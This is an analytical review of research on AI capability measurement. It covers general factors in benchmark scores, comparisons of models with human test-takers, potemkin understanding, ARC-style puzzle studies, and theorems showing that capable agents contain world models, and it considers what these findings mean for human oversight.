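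In one passage, Krakauer reports 28 positive correlations among six tests, but six tests form only 15 pairs. He also reports 28 among eight tests, which is the correct number of pairs, with an average of 0.82. That average would give 86% for five tests, as in the example above, while 90% requires an average of about 0.875. The 0.82 and the 90% can both be right because they come from different sets of tests. The miscount doesn't affect the 90%, which is the first eigenvalue for the five core tests, 4.50, divided by five.

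The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the first component's share, which declines across successive groups of models released around the same time. The models' general scores rise with release date. On the five core tests, the share was 92% for seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for seven models from the following six months. On a set of four tests, it fell to 64% after September 2024, but that figure rests on four models, too few to establish a second factor.

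Krakauer attributes this to AI companies beginning to specialise after they had all been scaling up the same approach. That is plausible, but average scores on the five tests also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models cluster near the top of a test, they differ less in overall ability, so the general share could shrink even if no company had specialised.

The general factor is smaller when the tests are more varied. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of the underlying data captures only about half of the variance. A second component is on the border of statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most are versions of Anthropic's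 Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one, which it called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the result conflicts less with the idea of a single factor than it first appears to. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since factor analysis needs a set that covers most of the relevant abilities, and nobody yet knows what that set is for AI.

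### What a gap in understanding would look like

If AI were highly competent but understood little, scores on knowledge tests would correlate strongly with one another, and so would scores on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but the correlations between the two groups would be much weaker. Factor analysis would then produce a separate factor for this kind of reasoning. Models would also have to gain knowledge first and the ability to reason about new problems later or not at all.

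None of these studies has found a clear case. Ilić and Gignac expected a separate factor for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but no acceptable model of the data contained one. However, their tests were unlikely to reveal one. One of the three reasoning tests involves identifying the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, which depends heavily on familiarity with such situations.

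Krakauer looked for smaller groups of abilities by removing the general component and correlating what was left. Competition mathematics then grouped with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Doctoral-level science requires a great deal of both reasoning and knowledge, so these groups don't separate the two. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24. Subtracting a nearly equally weighted average of five scores from each score makes the remainders correlate at about −1/4 on average, whatever the models are like, but Krakauer interprets the many negative correlations as trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another.

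The closest evidence for a reasoning factor that lags behind other abilities comes from an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), which analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles. One factor covered simple counting and parsing and rose early as models grew. Another covered sarcasm, common sense and some logic and rose later. A third covered puzzles with several steps, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them, and appeared mostly in the largest models. This third factor lags, but it appears as models grow, so it gives no reason to expect a permanent gap. The puzzles come from a public collection, so the models may have encountered them in training.

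*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a creativity factor that correlated at 0.55 with a test of reasoning about altered alphabets and at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. Creativity is therefore partly separate from both. The two correlations are statistically indistinguishable, so they are no evidence that models' creativity depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

Even if every study had found a single factor, AI could still have a serious weakness in novel reasoning. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so subtracting 30 points from every model's reasoning score would leave every correlation unchanged. To find a weakness that all models share to the same degree, researchers have to compare models with people.

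### Comparing models with people

Haznitrama and colleagues made such a comparison with NeuroCognition, three psychological tests that they adapted for AI. In the first, Raven's matrices, the player works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid. In the second, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens, avoiding boxes already known to be empty. In the third, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning.

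Across ten models from 2025, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the new tests rank models much as the old ones do. The exception was the picture version of the matrices, which correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles in which the solver has to infer a new rule each time. The ARC-AGI 2 figure covers only six models.

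This could be the beginning of a separate factor for novel reasoning, but it could also reflect how well the models handle images. The best models matched or beat the human volunteers on the text versions of all three tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also points out that fluid reasoning includes deduction and reasoning about quantities as well as finding patterns, so one test with figures cannot represent all of it.

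The errors are more informative than the correlations. In the box search, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had already opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of past moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information. Only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower in the same conditions that people found hard. The human sample was only 11 people, but the results suggest that a model can have a high general score and still fail at something most people find easy.

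A model that fails on a picture of boxes may lack the principle or may be unable to apply it. Experiments can distinguish these cases by teaching or eliciting the principle and then checking whether the model uses it.

### Could the factor just be size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the general factor might be little more than a measure of size, which is roughly what Kearns argues. In a standard analysis of the 19 sets of puzzles, one dominant factor explained 72% of their shared variance, and model size accounted for nearly half of the differences in that factor. Kearns then added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to account for their S-shaped rise as models grow. This analysis found three factors instead of one dominant factor, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance.

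But Kearns also ran the analysis on the rescaled scores without controlling for size, and got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling, rather than the control for size, seems to have split the general factor. The analysis also allows the new factors to correlate, so a general factor could still underlie them.

Other results in the thesis suggest that the factor reflects more than size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each test, the average correlation dropped only from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as the correlations between human mental tests. Kearns also hid one set of puzzles at a time and predicted how the strongest models would do on it. Predictions based on the other puzzles beat predictions based on size alone in all 19 cases.

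Release date raises a similar worry, because later models are better at most things. Krakauer adjusted for this by subtracting from each model's score the score expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so general progress over time inflated the factor but does not fully explain it.

The general factor can reflect a real ability even if we know what causes it. Ilić and Gignac found that model size explained about a quarter of the variation in their general factor, and they compare this relationship to the one between neuron density and intelligence. Having a bigger network may be one way models acquire general ability.

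### One ability or many that rise together?

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them.

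Psychologists have argued about whether ability is one thing or many since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise in test scores without any general ability. Suppose there is a large pool of small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 82% of them. Any two tests would then correlate at about 0.82 because they use many of the same skills. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical factor, which is a fact about the scores, from a general capacity, which is only one possible cause of it.

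The distinction matters for oversight because it affects how models handle unfamiliar tasks. In the deep world, a model that does well on existing tests will probably cope with a new kind of task. In the contingent world, its competence may end where its developers stopped collecting training data, so people who can handle unfamiliar cases would be valuable. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming and Claude did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. A better test would be whether general scores predict results on an unusual benchmark, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

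### Differences between models and what happens inside one

We could build a hundred versions of LOOK-UP, the program that stores observed answers, each with a table that covers more of every subject than the last. Versions with larger tables would score higher on every test, so factor analysis would find a large general factor, though none of the programs would understand anything. A hundred identical copies of EQUATION, which computes its answers from a formula, would produce no factor because their scores would not differ. The factor describes how a population of models varies, and we can't infer from it how any one of them solves a problem.

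Statistics can only partly answer this objection. A factor that predicts scores on new tests is useful whether or not anyone knows what produces it, and success on new tests makes pure memorisation less likely. But that success doesn't show whether a model grasped a principle or combined heuristics. For this reason, Kearns makes no causal claims, and suggests that researchers intervene on the parts of a network linked to particular abilities.

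### Whether the tests measure the same thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns sets out two classic requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities do. AI benchmarks meet the first requirement well and the second rather poorly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one mathematics test therefore predicts its scores on other mathematics tests only slightly better than it predicts its scores in unrelated subjects.

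In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that scores on public rankings contain substantial measurement noise, so a higher rank may not reflect a real difference in ability.

A more radical objection is that tests designed for people can't measure AI at all. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) gave nine models tests based on the leading theory of human intelligence, which places *g* above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge. Reddy calls applying such tests to AI a category error, because the theory came from studying minds that have limited memory and process information step by step.

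The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because its results seem to reflect faults in the marking rather than an alien mind. The abstract gives the models' accuracy on knowledge questions as both near zero and 100%, and a second marking method, in which another AI model judged the answers, gave 25 to 62%. In Reddy's own example, a model scored zero because it named Paris as the capital of France in a full sentence instead of answering with the single word "Paris".

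The flaws in the experiment don't refute the objection. Haznitrama and colleagues provide better evidence for it, since the box search tests memory in people but something else in models that can reread every move. Researchers can address the objection by checking what a test predicts among AI systems before relying on it to assess them. Even if a test passes that check, it may not provide any basis for comparing an AI's score with a person's.

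Researchers can also study how broadly a system performs without assuming a hidden trait called intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose plotting a system's success rate against task difficulty. Suppose two systems each get 80% of their tasks right. One succeeds at everything up to a certain difficulty and fails beyond it, while the other fails at random on easy and hard tasks alike. The first is much easier to oversee, because people know where to look for its mistakes. The method works only if the measure of difficulty suits the system, and as the box search shows, tasks that are easy for people can be hard for AI.

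### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

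Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Studies of general factors partly answer this concern, because they find strong correlations among AI models on current benchmarks. A single scale therefore summarises the differences between those models fairly well. But it doesn't follow that the same scale can include people, whose strengths and weaknesses form a different pattern. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't find city hall, and correlations among calculators wouldn't show how to weigh that ability against that inability.

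Their argument also implies that an odd mistake says less about an AI's general ability than about a person's. A person who confused a strawberry with a toy poodle would probably have something badly wrong with them, but an image classifier can make that mistake and still recognise most objects very well. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The elementary errors that Mitchell collected are therefore weaker evidence against AI's general ability than they first appear. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence that an AI has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

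Strange errors are a problem for an overseer whatever they imply about intelligence. When a colleague solves a hard problem, we usually assume that she can handle the easy ones, and we check those less closely. That assumption is much less safe with an AI system. A hospital could reasonably use general scores to help choose between two models, but not to decide which scans the radiologist can skip.

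## Experiments on whether models can use a rule they appear to know

If a medical student can explain clearly what a bleed looks like on a head scan, her teacher can reasonably expect her to recognise one, because someone who understands a rule can usually use it in more than one way. Several research groups have tested whether this inference also works for AI models. They find a task that a model gets right, then give it other tasks that a person who understood the concept could do. If the model fails those, its first answer was weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person.

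### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that exams work for people because those who misunderstand a concept tend to do so consistently. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can find it with a few questions.

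The paper then defines a *keystone*, a minimal set of questions that people can answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept. Understanding it here means having an interpretation that correctly sorts every possible example or definition into valid and invalid. But a model may interpret the concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which the paper calls "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

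In one experiment, seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples of it, generate an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. They got about 27% of the classification questions wrong (reported as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1) and failed 40% of the time on each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it could tell that the word didn't rhyme.

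A model might fail like this because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no consistent idea of it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for inconsistency by having each model produce an example and then asking it, in a separate query, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, did so only about 2% of the time, yet it failed the other tasks about as often as the other models did. Inconsistency therefore can't fully explain the failures. R1 may have had stable misconceptions, or its standards may have differed from the markers'.

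Nobody gave the same tasks to people, which is a serious gap. The paper reports some errors that no one who understood the concept would make, but some of its questions look hard for anyone. For example, the psychology questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases the posts showed. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still disagree with the experts about a particular post.

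### Skill, intelligence and the ARC puzzles

Haikus and rhyme schemes appear all over the internet, so a model could learn to define them from some texts and imitate them from others. Puzzles with new rules give a cleaner test, and François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to provide them. He equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills, not with skill itself, so he wanted each problem to require a skill the solver didn't already have.

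An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of these puzzles to 260 people and allowed three attempts at each. Participants solved about 90% in a supervised experiment and 80% in an online one. Those who failed often produced the same wrong grid, which supports the assumption behind keystones that human misunderstandings are few and structured.

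### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that language models understand as people do, co-wrote the most detailed study of how models solve such puzzles, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles and people solved 73.0%.

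The team also asked for the rule in words and sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the examples in another way, and those that didn't fit them. The table shows how the rules behind correct answers divided among these groups. "Tools" means the model could write and run code.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
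|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with tools | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with tools | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Excluding unclear answers, 91% of the human rules were the intended ones. If every unclear human rule was actually unintended, people's lead over o3 with tools would shrink to about one percentage point. That is unlikely, since many of those participants probably understood the puzzle but wrote carelessly, but the size of the lead is still uncertain. The stronger finding is that about a fifth of o3's correct answers came with an unintended rule, compared with 3% of people's.

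One puzzle shows a line of coloured squares, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, put their code numbers in order, and take the second smallest. The rule fitted every example and gave the right answer. But the code numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could make the rule fail without changing the puzzle.

The team ran a similar test on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits with punctuation marks and other symbols. On the original ARC puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The model seems to have relied partly on the numbers, though rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read.

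Claude's rule isn't exactly a mistake, because it fits all the evidence Claude had. "The middle one" is a better answer mainly because people find it simpler and more natural. People might also have noticed numerical patterns if they had worked from digits, but nobody has tested this. Even when the rule is valid, the mismatch is still a problem for an overseer who sees the right answers, assumes the model looks for the middle, and expects it to solve the next grid. The network that used rulers to classify skin lesions misled people in much the same way.

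A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the models' own grids more than 90% of the time, so they are reasonable evidence about the process but not proof. The models also didn't always take the same approach to a puzzle. When the team ran 48 of the test cases three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56% of them.

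### When accuracy understates what a model has grasped

The models were much less accurate when they saw pictures instead of digits. Even with tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles, Claude for 6.9% and Gemini for 5.8%. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them, Claude for 14.4% and Gemini for 23.5%, about four times its share of right grids.

Many of the failures were visual errors, such as misjudging the size of a grid or putting an object slightly out of place. GPT-5 had similar trouble with the pictures in the box search until it also received a text description. Someone who judged these models by accuracy alone would greatly underestimate how well they understood the picture puzzles. So a low score is not always good evidence that AI's competence comes without deep understanding, which is the first premise of the oversight argument.

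### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined the two approaches by applying Mancoridis and colleagues' method to ARC. For each of 400 public puzzles, a model had to do the following in separate conversations:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it, with no mistakes;
- create a new pair that follows it;
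- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a starting grid that would produce it.

The team marked the answers using computer programs that carry out the correct rule. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, which no model could have seen in training. In the table, "all five" means the model passed every test for a puzzle.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | All five | All five if results were independent | New puzzles: ordinary accuracy | New puzzles: all five |
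|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

The three proprietary models, which scored highest, solved 84 to 89% of the public puzzles in the ordinary way. Across all five models, the share fell to between 21 and 58% when a model had to pass every test, and to between 1 and 8% on the new puzzles.

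Much of the first drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests on the same puzzle. A solver that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if its results on each test were independent. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests on 74%, 84%, 77%, 84% and 85% of the public puzzles, so if its results were independent, it would pass all five on 34% of them. It passed all five on 47%, because a puzzle that is easy on one test tends to be easy on the others.

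The team therefore checked whether five different tests expose more failures than one test repeated five times. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Running each test once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and running a single test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability rather than a special difficulty in moving from one use of the rule to another. Without the test of creating new pairs, the rates are nearly equal, at 15.0% for different tests and 14.4% for a repeated test.

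Better evidence of potemkin understanding comes from cases where a model had written a correct program, meaning one that worked on the puzzle's own training and test grids. Beger and colleagues emphasise that when such a model then answered another test wrongly, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program, so this figure was almost certain to be low. The error rate is more informative. By the paper's counts, GPT-5.4 misjudged 90 of 3,185 pairs of grids (about 3%) after writing a correct program, while MiniMax, the weakest model on this measure, misjudged 17%. When the models had to create a new pair, they failed between 7 and 22% of the time.

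So the models sometimes fail to use a rule they have just stated correctly in code, but the best of them rarely do so when judging familiar kinds of grid. These error rates are much lower than the roughly 27% that Mancoridis and colleagues found for older models, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

The results on the new puzzles are harder to interpret. Developers have reportedly trained some of these models on the public puzzles, so the drop probably reflects the models' unfamiliarity with the new ones. But the new puzzles also seem to be harder, and ordinary accuracy on them fell to between 17 and 64%. A model that can't work out a puzzle's rule will also fail the other tests, so those failures don't show that it can't use a rule it knows.

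Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. When the team turned off Claude's extended thinking, its score for passing all five tests on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, so more thinking might well have raised the other models' scores.

The team didn't give the five tests to people. For each new puzzle, they only checked that at least one colleague other than its author could produce the right grid. Many people who can solve a puzzle couldn't write a program for it, but we wouldn't say they had failed to understand the rule. People might also make a careless mistake in one of five judgments about fiddly coloured grids.

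In the classification test on the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids that people had made, but at most 3% of each kind of computer-generated wrong grid. Some of the human grids may follow an unintended rule that also fits the examples, in which case GPT-5.4 was not really wrong to accept them. Others contain plausible mistakes, and a model that misses such mistakes would be a poor checker of human work.

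### Ten chances to apply the same rule

A simpler way to test whether a model has a general rule is to make the model apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for new puzzles and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

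The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten for about 63% of the puzzles. That figure would have been about 1% if it had had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual 23% falls between these two figures. The model often found something that worked for part of a puzzle, such as a rule that covers most cases or a correct rule that it applied unreliably.

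As with PotARCin, the strict standard of solving all ten grids needs a human comparison, which nobody has made. Someone who got each grid right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all ten for only 35% of the puzzles. The puzzles seem fair, since the team reviewed them by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of them.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the patterns of activity inside Qwen after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared each puzzle's pattern with the patterns for two others, one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that used a different operation. The pattern was closer to that of the puzzle with the same operation up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grouping puzzles by their intended concepts, such as "inside and outside", gave a lower figure of 64.5%. When the researchers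 compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations was still 72%, so visual resemblance doesn't explain most of the similarity.

Qwen therefore seems to represent the kind of change a puzzle requires, even when the grids look quite different. This is more abstract than memorising grids, and it fits Qwen's behaviour well, because a model could identify recolouring as the right change and still recolour the wrong object. But the evidence is only correlational, and to show that Qwen relies on these patterns, researchers would have to change them and see whether its answers changed too.

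The same study illustrates Chollet's distinction. The researchers trained a tiny model, with about 18 million adjustable numbers, only on these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the large models had with three. The extra practice made it more skilful but, by Chollet's definition, no more intelligent.

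### Is the gap closing?

Ordinary scores on new puzzles have risen quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the latest ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on a private set of puzzles, up from 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

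ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with similar software.

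The large difference between Astra's two scores shows how much a low score can depend on the test's set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories.

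AI has largely closed the gap with people in success on unfamiliar puzzles and games. Astra's results also bear on whether models can use rules. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track what had happened and plan its next moves. A player that finishes in fewer moves than most people is probably predicting what its actions will do rather than relying on trial and error. Such prediction is close to the what-if reasoning that understanding requires.

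The scores don't measure how well the newest models would do if they also had to state each rule, judge other people's attempts and repair them. The strongest models tested in PotARCin are older than Astra, and a competition entry built for ARC-AGI-2 may be good at little else. The gap between solving a problem and using its rule elsewhere has probably narrowed as well, but nobody has shown by how much. Needing few moves also isn't quite what Chollet means by efficiency, because Astra had vastly more experience before its first game than any human player.

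### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that a model may fail to use a rule it can state because of gaps in its training data. Models learn mostly from what people produce, such as text, pictures and code, which contain few traces of the thinking behind them. The paper uses "cognitive dark matter" to mean brain functions that shape intelligent behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. These include metacognition, which is monitoring and correcting one's own thinking, and the flexibility to drop a failing strategy.

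In one experiment, researchers asked leading models to write a web app for practising chess endgames that can be won in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for the board, but the positions they set up were often impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer would probably have struggled with the code, but would at least have checked that people could use the app to practise endgames.

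Mineault and colleagues find a similar pattern in how success declines on longer tasks. If a model had the same small chance of failing at every step and never recovered, its success rate on a task of length *t* would be 2^(−*t*/*t*₅₀), where *t*₅₀ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would then be 0.32 times *t*₅₀. A lower ratio between these two lengths means that success falls more slowly on the longest tasks, as one would expect of someone who notices and fixes mistakes. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, *t*₅₀ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. Models seem to have become much less likely to make a mistake at each step without getting much better at recovering from one. However, differences between workers could explain part of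 the human figure, because a mixture of strong and weak workers also produces a low ratio.

This proposal fits GPT-4o's failed rhyme particularly well. When asked, the model could tell that the word didn't rhyme, but it hadn't checked before answering. The proposal also fits the improvement in Claude's PotARCin scores when it had time to think. It explains less about Claude's rule for the middle square, which needed a different idea of what the puzzle was about.

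Mineault and colleagues want to train models on records of human thinking, including eye movements, brain activity, and what people say when they think aloud as they work. Large datasets of this kind don't exist yet for the abilities on their list, so Astra's success in unfamiliar games must have come mostly from something else. Ordinary methods may be able to recover some of what is missing.

If models fail because they don't check their work, people may have an advantage in oversight even where they know less about the subject. Someone who plays chess far worse than a computer can still think to check whether a position is legal. But that advantage may not last, because the chess app had already loaded a software library that could have done this check.

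## What has been found inside models

Behavioural experiments don't directly show what produces a model's behaviour. Someone who watches a model win an unfamiliar game in very few moves may suspect that it represents the game internally, but can't see what that representation is like. Theorists can narrow the possibilities by proving that any system with certain abilities must contain a world model. Other researchers examine the inside of the network directly.

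### A proof that capable agents contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal, observes the state of its environment, and chooses one action after another. They define a world model narrowly, as a good approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probability *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that the environment moves to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Anyone who knew all these probabilities could simulate whatever might happen in the environment.

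The proof relies on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state completely, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

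The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90% of the time, this agent has to achieve it at least 81% of the time.

Someone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the error is at most

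|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 80% of pushes. An experimenter counts the robot as successful if it first presses a green button and the door then opens at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or if it first presses a red button and the door then opens more than *k* times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press. When *k* is 60, a competent robot presses red, because the door will almost certainly open more than 60 times. When *k* is 90, it presses green. The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time and finds that the robot switches at about 80. The experimenter can then conclude that the door opens on about 80 pushes in 100, without the robot stating a probability or anyone looking inside it.

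Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, δ has to be below one half. Randomising therefore doesn't remove an agent's need for a world model.

The bound becomes tighter as goals get longer. For the sticky door, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.006 at depth 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which are often the ones overseers worry about most. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or give it a probability of one in 200, and still be as competent as the theorem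 requires.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only one-step goals. The formula divides by *n* − 1, which is zero in that case, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that even a perfect one-step agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work next, whether that action works 90% of the time or 9%. But a maintenance robot with a longer goal, which can either repair a machine in twenty steps or go and find an engineer, has to weigh how likely each plan is to succeed.

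### What the recovered model may lack

The theorem is a serious problem for the view that AI could become generally capable through memorised reactions alone. But a world model in this sense can fall well short of deep understanding. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where a complete world model is a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. This table can answer many more questions than LOOK-UP's list of falling distances because it covers the result of every action in every state. However, it needn't contain any principle connecting its entries, so it may be neither compact nor explanatory.

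The table can also leave out causes. Suppose temperature and humidity always change in the same step. The transition probabilities record how often each combination occurs, but they don't show whether temperature affects humidity or the other way round. So an agent could achieve all its goals without the information needed to predict what would happen if somebody changed only the humidity. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt when the environment changes, which is when people most need an overseer.

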